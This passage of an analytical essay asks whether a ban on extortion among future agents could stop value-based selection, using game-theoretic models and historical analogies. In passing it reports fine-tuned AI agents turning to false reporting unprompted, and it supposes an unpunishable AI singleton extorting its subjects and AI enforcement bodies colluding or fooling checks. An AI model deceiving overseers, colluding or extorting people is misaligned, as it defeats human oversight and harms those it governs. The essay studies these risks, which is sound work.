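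The simulation also provides little evidence about how the last extorter would treat its victims once it was secure, which is when a ban on extortion would face its hardest test. Nardin and colleagues note that a monopolist may have an incentive to raise its demands, but their extorters can't change their policies. New extorters can't enter either, so the fighting ends when one is left. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, the fighting never ends because new lords join whenever it is profitable. The simulation is still reasonable evidence that several overlapping rackets are worse than one.

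### A single authority over every agent

The most powerful possible enforcer would be a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be a dictator, an elected world government or an AI system. Its powers would include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy.

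Such an authority could probably end most private extortion. It could make every agent contribute to enforcement, deny extortioners any refuge, and stop Alice from building a button.

But no outsider could punish the authority itself. The chance of punishment, q, in the formula for Alice's expected gain would be zero, and such a powerful agent would probably lose very little by carrying out a threat. The corrupt judge feared losing fees, and Feng needed people to tax. Olson's and Tilly's historical cases all involve rulers whom people could overthrow, desert or refuse to pay, so they are weak evidence about an authority without any of these weaknesses.

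An authority this strong might have little need for extortion, because it could take most of what it wanted. It would need threats mainly to get things it couldn't seize, such as cooperation or a secret. But it might have little reason to protect anyone. Olson's stationary bandit looks after its subjects because it taxes what they produce. An AI system that ran its own factories wouldn't depend on anyone else's work, so it would lose little if its subjects had nothing left.

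Extortion could also survive among the enforcing authority's lower ranks. Tilly points out that European kings relied on local lords, who had some access to the government's forces and a lot of freedom in using them. A singleton's inspectors could likewise demand payments for favourable reports. This would be less likely if every inspector were a copy of the same loyal AI system, but then probably nobody inside the authority would resist if its leadership turned to extortion.

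### Dividing the authority's powers

An absolute ruler can promise not to rob anyone, but Olson points out that no judge can enforce the promise because the ruler can overrule every judge. Only a body with independent power can enforce it. Olson thinks such bodies arise when no group is strong enough to defeat the others and the groups are too mixed together to set up separate territories. His main example is England in 1689. After long conflict, no faction could dominate the rest, so their leaders agreed on a parliament that included them all. They also wanted independent judges and a bill of rights as insurance against each other.

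This suggests that agents should divide an authority's powers while they are still fairly equal in strength, because one that can defeat the others has little reason to agree. Dividing the powers by task seems safer than dividing them by territory. One body could investigate, another judge and another carry out penalties, whereas giving several armed enforcers a territory each could lead to the kind of fighting that Konrad and Skaperdas describe.

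Suppose each of these three bodies has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and all three must agree before anyone penalises Bob. The chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1%, so he is fairly safe from extortion by the enforcers. But any one corrupt body can protect Alice by refusing to act, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 27%, so dividing powers this way does more to protect the innocent than to catch the guilty.

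If all three bodies run on the same AI model, they will probably share its flaws and may fail together. Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents turned to false reporting without being instructed to, and similar systems in different offices might do the same. Separate bodies could also collude. Benson (1999) observes in *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance* that institutions can also evolve to coordinate extortion.

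### A right to leave

Bob's defence against the corrupt judge was to stay away. Owners of capital do something similar when they move it from dictatorships to stable democracies, even though the returns there, as Olson notes, may be modest. The option to leave protects Bob less the more it would cost him to move. If another authority offers the same protection for $50 and moving would cost him $200, his current authority can charge up to $250 before he has a reason to leave.

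Under a singleton, an agent would have no other authority to move to. The singleton could let agents move between regions with different rules, but it would control all the regions and could withdraw that right at any time. A right to leave therefore works best when several authorities compete peacefully to attract agents. Konrad and Skaperdas think this kind of competition has been much rarer in history than violent competition.

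Leaving has two other drawbacks for a ban on extortion. Alice can leave too, and then threaten Bob from a place where the ban doesn't apply. And leaving protects only what Bob can take with him, which may not include the animals he cares about.

### Rules fixed in advance

Agents could try to build an authority that can't break its promises. Human rulers have never been able to offer this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make very reliable contracts possible. If agents could inspect an AI authority's code and be sure that the authority couldn't change it, they could limit its powers in advance, for example by capping what it collects and forbidding it to accept anything in return for dropping a case. Konrad and Skaperdas's peasants would be much better off with a ruler who could make a binding promise like this.

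The danger is that agents will make the wrong rules permanent. Ye and Steinhardt's original rule removed anyone who was reported, which might have looked like firm enforcement to someone who hadn't seen it in use. An authority that could never change the rule would have kept expelling well-behaved agents. Even their improved version may fail against agents that learn to fool the checks.

If the authority's rules can be changed, whoever controls the procedure for changing them can remove the limits on the authority. Requiring nearly everyone to agree would make that harder, but it would also let a few agents that profit from a loophole keep it open. A reasonable compromise might be to make the limits on the authority's demands very hard to change and its methods of detecting extortion easier to change. Extortioners will keep finding ways around any method of detection, but a cap on what the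 authority may take should need revision much less often.

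## Would a ban stop extortion from selecting among values?

Even an authority that never abused its power would miss some threats, so a realistic ban would reduce extortion without ending it. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the remaining payments move resources from agents that are easy to threaten to agents that aren't. Nobody has measured that speed, but a simple model with illustrative numbers shows what matters most.

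### How fast shares would shift

Suppose a group of agents cares about things that others can threaten, and hands over a fraction t of its holdings in each period. Everyone's holdings otherwise grow at the same rate, so only these payments change the group's share of the total. If it starts with a share s, its share after n periods is

s × (1 − t)ⁿ

At t = 1%, the share halves in about 69 periods. A ban that prevents 90% of payments lowers t to 0.1%, and the share then halves in about 693 periods. Selection is ten times slower, but the group still ends up with almost nothing if extortion continues for long enough.

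Enforcement also uses resources, and its effect on each agent's share of total resources depends on who provides them. If every agent gives up the same percentage of its holdings, shares don't change. If only the targets of extortion contribute, enforcement shrinks their share, just as ransoms do.

| Arrangement | Group's net loss per period | Periods until its share halves |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1% | 69 |
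| Ban stops 90% of payments, and everyone shares the cost | 0.1% | 693 |
| Same ban, but the group alone pays for it, at 0.4% of its holdings | 0.5% | 138 |
| Same ban, but the group alone pays for it, at 0.9% of its holdings | 1% | 69 |
| Everyone shares the cost, and fines fully compensate the group | 0% | never |

Fines could cancel the remaining loss. If the authorities catch half of all extortioners, a $2,000 fine paid to the target makes up, on average, for a $1,000 ransom. A fine of that size also makes it unprofitable to threaten someone who is certain to pay, so a fine large enough to compensate targets fully also tends to deter extortion. But targets who keep quiet get nothing back, and those who expect compensation have less reason to refuse to pay. Fines also don't restore the group's share if the enforcer keeps them.

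The model omits threats that extortionists carry out. Some would lower the group's share by destroying its property. Others, such as mistreating animals, would leave its share intact, so a stable share doesn't prove that a ban is working.

The outcome also depends on whether holdings grow at the same rate. If the group's holdings grow faster than everyone else's by d per period, and d is greater than t, its share settles at roughly 1 − t/d. With d at 2%, the group would keep about half of all resources without a ban and about 95% with one. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect some such advantage: people who care impartially about the future are likely to save more. They add that selfish or misguided people can be patient too, and that the most important decisions may come before higher savings have had time to matter.

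Differences within the group could also matter. Suppose the group starts with half of all resources, and members who never pay own a tenth of that half. After 500 periods without a ban, the members who pay have almost nothing, but those who refuse still own 5% of the total, unless executed threats have damaged their property. Extortion would then have selected for stubbornness rather than indifference.

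Finally, t probably wouldn't stay constant, because each payment can make the next threat stronger. The political scientist James Fearon studied a related problem, in which two states bargain repeatedly over territory that also affects which of them would win a war. One state steadily loses territory through a series of small concessions, known as "salami tactics", but the states never fight, so no threat is carried out. This result requires that neither state likes risk, that they can divide the territory as finely as they want, and that small changes in territory cause only small changes in the odds of winning.

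### Paying extortioners to join

Successful extortioners would lose by a ban, and James Buchanan's *Constitutional Contract* (1975) explains what they might ask for in return for accepting one. Buchanan, an economist, imagines two people on an island without laws. Each divides their effort between producing goods, guarding them and stealing from the other. They eventually reach a point where neither gains by changing tactics, and both can see what they would get without an agreement. Both could usually gain by agreeing to put less effort into attack and defence.

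However, the agreement doesn't have to let people keep everything they produce. Someone with poor land and a talent for theft may be better off without property rights. Buchanan concludes that such a person will accept them only after receiving some of the other party's goods.

The same reasoning applies to Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice can produce 20 units a year and Bob can produce 100. Without a ban, Alice spends 5 units on making threats, Bob spends 10 on defence, and Alice extorts 30 from him.

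| | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Ban without compensation for Alice | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Ban, with Bob paying Alice 32.5 a year | 52.5 | 67.5 | 120 |

Alice won't join the ban for less than 25 a year, and Bob won't pay more than 40. If they share the gain equally, he pays 32.5, which is more than she used to extort. Both are better off, but Bob still transfers resources to Alice, now under a more acceptable label.

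A single payment, which is what Buchanan has in mind, would end the yearly transfers, but it could be very large. Suppose extortioners take 1% of a group's remaining holdings each period, and nobody's holdings grow. If the extortioners value each period's takings 5% less than the previous period's, they would want about 17% of the group's holdings in exchange for stopping. If they value them only 1% less, they would want about half. Buying out very patient extortioners could therefore cause much of the shift that the ban was meant to prevent.

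Buchanan notes that a person may also do better without property rights if the other person has moral objections to stealing. An agent with scruples would then be worse off both before the agreement, because it would forgo profitable threats, and while negotiating the terms, because its bargaining position would be weaker. Agents that expected a negotiation would also have a reason to build buttons beforehand, so that they could demand concessions for giving them up.

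Buchanan compares the state to a referee whom two boys appoint for a game of marbles. The referee enforces the rules but doesn't decide how many marbles each boy starts with. Such an enforcer would protect an extortioner's earlier gains just as it would protect anyone else's property. Gauthier's rule against bargaining from coerced positions would exclude those gains, but only if strong extortioners accepted it.

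In Buchanan's most extreme case, weak people agree to work for strong ones in return for keeping slightly more than they need to survive. *Exchanges with and without the sword* discusses the objection that, by this logic, abolishing slavery would require the slaveowners' consent. It suggests adding a right of exit to separate voluntary exchanges from those that depend on force. This seems the right response where targets can leave, but Bob couldn't escape most threats worth banning by leaving.

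Some strong agents might join without payment because peace is more profitable. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans should give AI systems certain legal rights, including the right to sue for harm, so that humans and AI systems could make many small trades that benefit both. Each would then have more to lose from conflict. In the example above, if the ban let Alice earn more than 25 a year from new trade, she would gain by joining even if Bob paid her nothing.

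This works only if Alice wants something that Bob can supply. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect small gains from trade between groups that want as many resources as possible and have different, very specific uses for them. They add that people who agree about what matters can have less to trade. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, each may find it easier to make a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with each other. The agents that compete hardest with each other would then have the least incentive to join, and a ban might need force as well as persuasion.

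### Could a majority impose the ban?

Christiano remarks that a majority can stop a minority. If agents that oppose extortion own 99% of the world's resources, they don't need the consent of the other 1%, and buying it would be a mistake. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system which reliably prevented the most harmful threats would be "mutually agreeable and stable".

These claims are compatible because a majority with the power to enforce a ban doesn't need everyone's agreement, as long as it stays united and remains a majority. Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubt seems most relevant where several groups are too strong for the others to coerce.

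In a footnote, the Forethought essay gives human law as one reason for doubt. Most legal systems already punish threats of violence, and many recognise duress as a defect in a contract, but they set a high threshold. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by saying he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. No existing legal system bans every value-destroying threat, which the essay treats as a sign that an objective line may be very difficult to draw. This is only moderate evidence, since human lawmakers have never had much reason to try. Few people today can threaten to create suffering on a huge scale just because someone else would hate it.

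Christiano's point is strongest when groups with more resources have more power, which may not always be the case. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raises the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, the majority would need to police every place where anyone might try. Waiting until the group made a threat could be too late.

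A ban that stops only some extortion can also lose the majority it depends on. Suppose agents with 60% of all resources support the ban, extortioners still take 0.1% of the supporters' resources each period, and whoever controls more than half of all resources can change the law. The supporters lose their majority after 183 periods, compared with 19 without a ban. The extortioners can then repeal the ban and take resources at the faster rate that applies without one.

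Sudden changes in power are more dangerous. Powell (2004) shows that large, rapid shifts in relative power can lead to wasteful conflict even when a peaceful bargain could leave everyone better off. For example, suppose all resources yield 100 units a year and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. Alice has an even chance of winning the remaining 80 if she fights this year, so war would give her 40 units a year on average. The others offer her 50 under a ban. But if her chance of winning will fall to 10% next year, they could cut her share to about 10 then. She may prefer to fight now unless they can bind themselves to maintain her share.

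The contrast with Fearon's salami tactics suggests that a ban would have a better chance if power changed slowly. Advanced AI could help by making promises more reliable, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, but it could also cause the kind of sudden shift that Powell describes. Alice would have to secure a binding promise before the balance of power changed, while the others still had a reason to make one.

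### Selection that continues under a ban

A ban would catch clumsy extortioners sooner than careful ones, so the remaining threats would increasingly come from agents good at hiding them. The share of payments that the ban missed could grow from its initial 10% unless detection improved as fast as concealment.

Some extortion might not need a threat. If Bob knows what Alice could do to the animals, he may send her a yearly gift and never mention them. Alice has declared nothing, so she has made no threat. An enforcer would have trouble telling this gift from an ordinary one, especially if Bob denied being afraid.

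Other threats would come from beyond the enforcer's reach. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Carlsmith is less sure that aliens exist, because the simplest explanation for why we see none is that life is extremely rare. But he accepts that a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness would lose to a fully developed power-seeking one, or get caught in an arms race with it. Colonists who left before the ban took effect could pose a similar problem much sooner.

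Lawful bargaining can also favour agents that care about fewer things. Suppose a deal between Alice and Bob would create 100 units of value for them to divide. If talks fail, Alice loses nothing, but Bob loses 40 because people he looks after will go without medicine. The Nash bargaining solution, which Baumann uses to estimate payments under surrogate goals, gives Alice 70 and Bob 30. Alice hasn't threatened anyone, and she didn't cause the shortage of medicine.

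Patience has a similar effect. In a standard model in which two sides take turns making offers, suppose Alice values a deal next round at 99% of the same deal now, while Bob values it at 95%. Alice gets about 84% of the gains if she makes the first offer and about 83% if Bob does. An agent that can't bear to see suffering continue during the talks is likely to be less patient. But an altruist who cares mainly about the distant future may be very patient, so this kind of selection doesn't always work against altruism.

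Competition limits how far lawful pressure can go. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares extortion with brinkmanship, by which it means threatening to wreck a deal unless the other side offers better terms. An extortioner with twenty targets may welcome one refusal, because carrying out the threat frightens the other nineteen. A negotiator who wrecks a deal also frightens others, but they can deal with someone else. Brinkmanship should therefore do badly where agents have many possible partners.

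The difference disappears when neither side can avoid the other, as with the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. It also shrinks when one buyer dominates a market. In the comments on the post, its author argues that if a supplier can sell only to one company, "I won't buy from you" amounts to a threat of ruin. A ban on extortion would do little about this unless it also kept markets competitive.

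Enforcement can shift resources between values too. If enforcers must use their own resources to punish, agents that refuse to harm anyone will keep more of theirs. If enforcers keep the fines, agents comfortable with punishment will gain. Small groups may also free ride on large ones. Suppose enforcement uses 1% of all resources and prevents losses of 5%, spread in proportion to holdings. A group that holds 30% of resources saves 1.5% of the total, so it would gain even if it did all the enforcement itself. A group that holds 1% saves only 0.05% of the total and will probably leave enforcement to others.

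### Disadvantages that have nothing to do with threats

Carlsmith mainly worries about value systems that would win without threatening anyone. His locust-like agents might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A rival that wanted to use the galaxy, even just to make paperclips, would not do this. If the extra speed decided who arrived first, the locusts would keep gaining territory even under a perfect ban on extortion.

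Carlsmith lists several less exotic handicaps as well. Most of them have little to do with threats.

| Possible disadvantage | Would a ban on threats remove it? |
|---|---|
| Caring about things that others can harm | largely, if the ban is effective |
| Refusing to make threats | yes, because rivals can't make them either |
| Refusing to lie or steal | no |
| Spending resources to stop one's values from drifting | no |
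| Taking time to reflect before acting | no |
| Holding values that are harder to persuade others of | no |
| Wanting to use resources instead of burning them to expand | no |

Some of these could matter far more than extortion. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim unowned resources in the solar system and gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the sun. It could then outgrow everyone else without military action. If two groups began as equals and only one grew a billionfold, the other's share would fall to about a billionth. Extortion at 1% per period would take about 2,000 periods to reduce a group's share that much.

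Competition in space may not be that harsh. The commenter who raised vacuum decay thinks there is roughly an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space. If they do, agents could keep what they had settled even if locusts expanded faster. On that estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of people who feel confident about how wars between galaxies would go, and that wariness seems reasonable.

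An agent that is hard to threaten might have other weaknesses. For instance, an agent that cares only about its own holdings may find it harder to win allies. Carlsmith points out that competitiveness depends on the setting, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. So ending extortion wouldn't necessarily shift the overall competition towards caring agents, and extortion wouldn't necessarily decide the outcome if it continued.

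Removing the other disadvantages would require much more intrusive rules. Carlsmith mentions limits on reproduction, space settlement and military power, and a ban on creating agents with certain values. A ban on threats leaves agents free to grow, trade and compete, so it is less intrusive but leaves most of Carlsmith's problem unsolved.

### When the pressure would vanish

Extortion would stop selecting among values if it cost every group the same percentage of its holdings, whatever the group cared about. The costs include ransoms, damage from executed threats, defence and enforcement, minus any compensation. In practice, this would probably require four things:

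- Nearly all threats are unprofitable, or fines make up for what the targets lose.
- Agents share the costs of enforcement in proportion to their holdings.
- Extortioners receive no continuing payment for obeying the ban.
- The ban covers every agent able to make a serious threat, and lasts as long as such agents exist.

The last condition, covering every capable agent, looks hardest to meet. It requires overpowering strong agents that refuse to join, including any that become strong later, and that brings back the danger of an enforcer too strong for anyone to punish. The other conditions look easier, since agents could share the burden fairly by changing a formula, and better monitoring could expose more hidden payments.

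Agents might not need to meet all four conditions forever. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that several events with extremely lasting effects are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive, including the widespread settlement of space and the creation of institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's). If a secure division of resources came after 50 periods, a group losing 1% per period would have lost about 40% of its share. With a ban that stopped 90% of payments, it would have lost only about 5%. But extortioners who saw such a settlement coming might make their largest demands just before it took effect.
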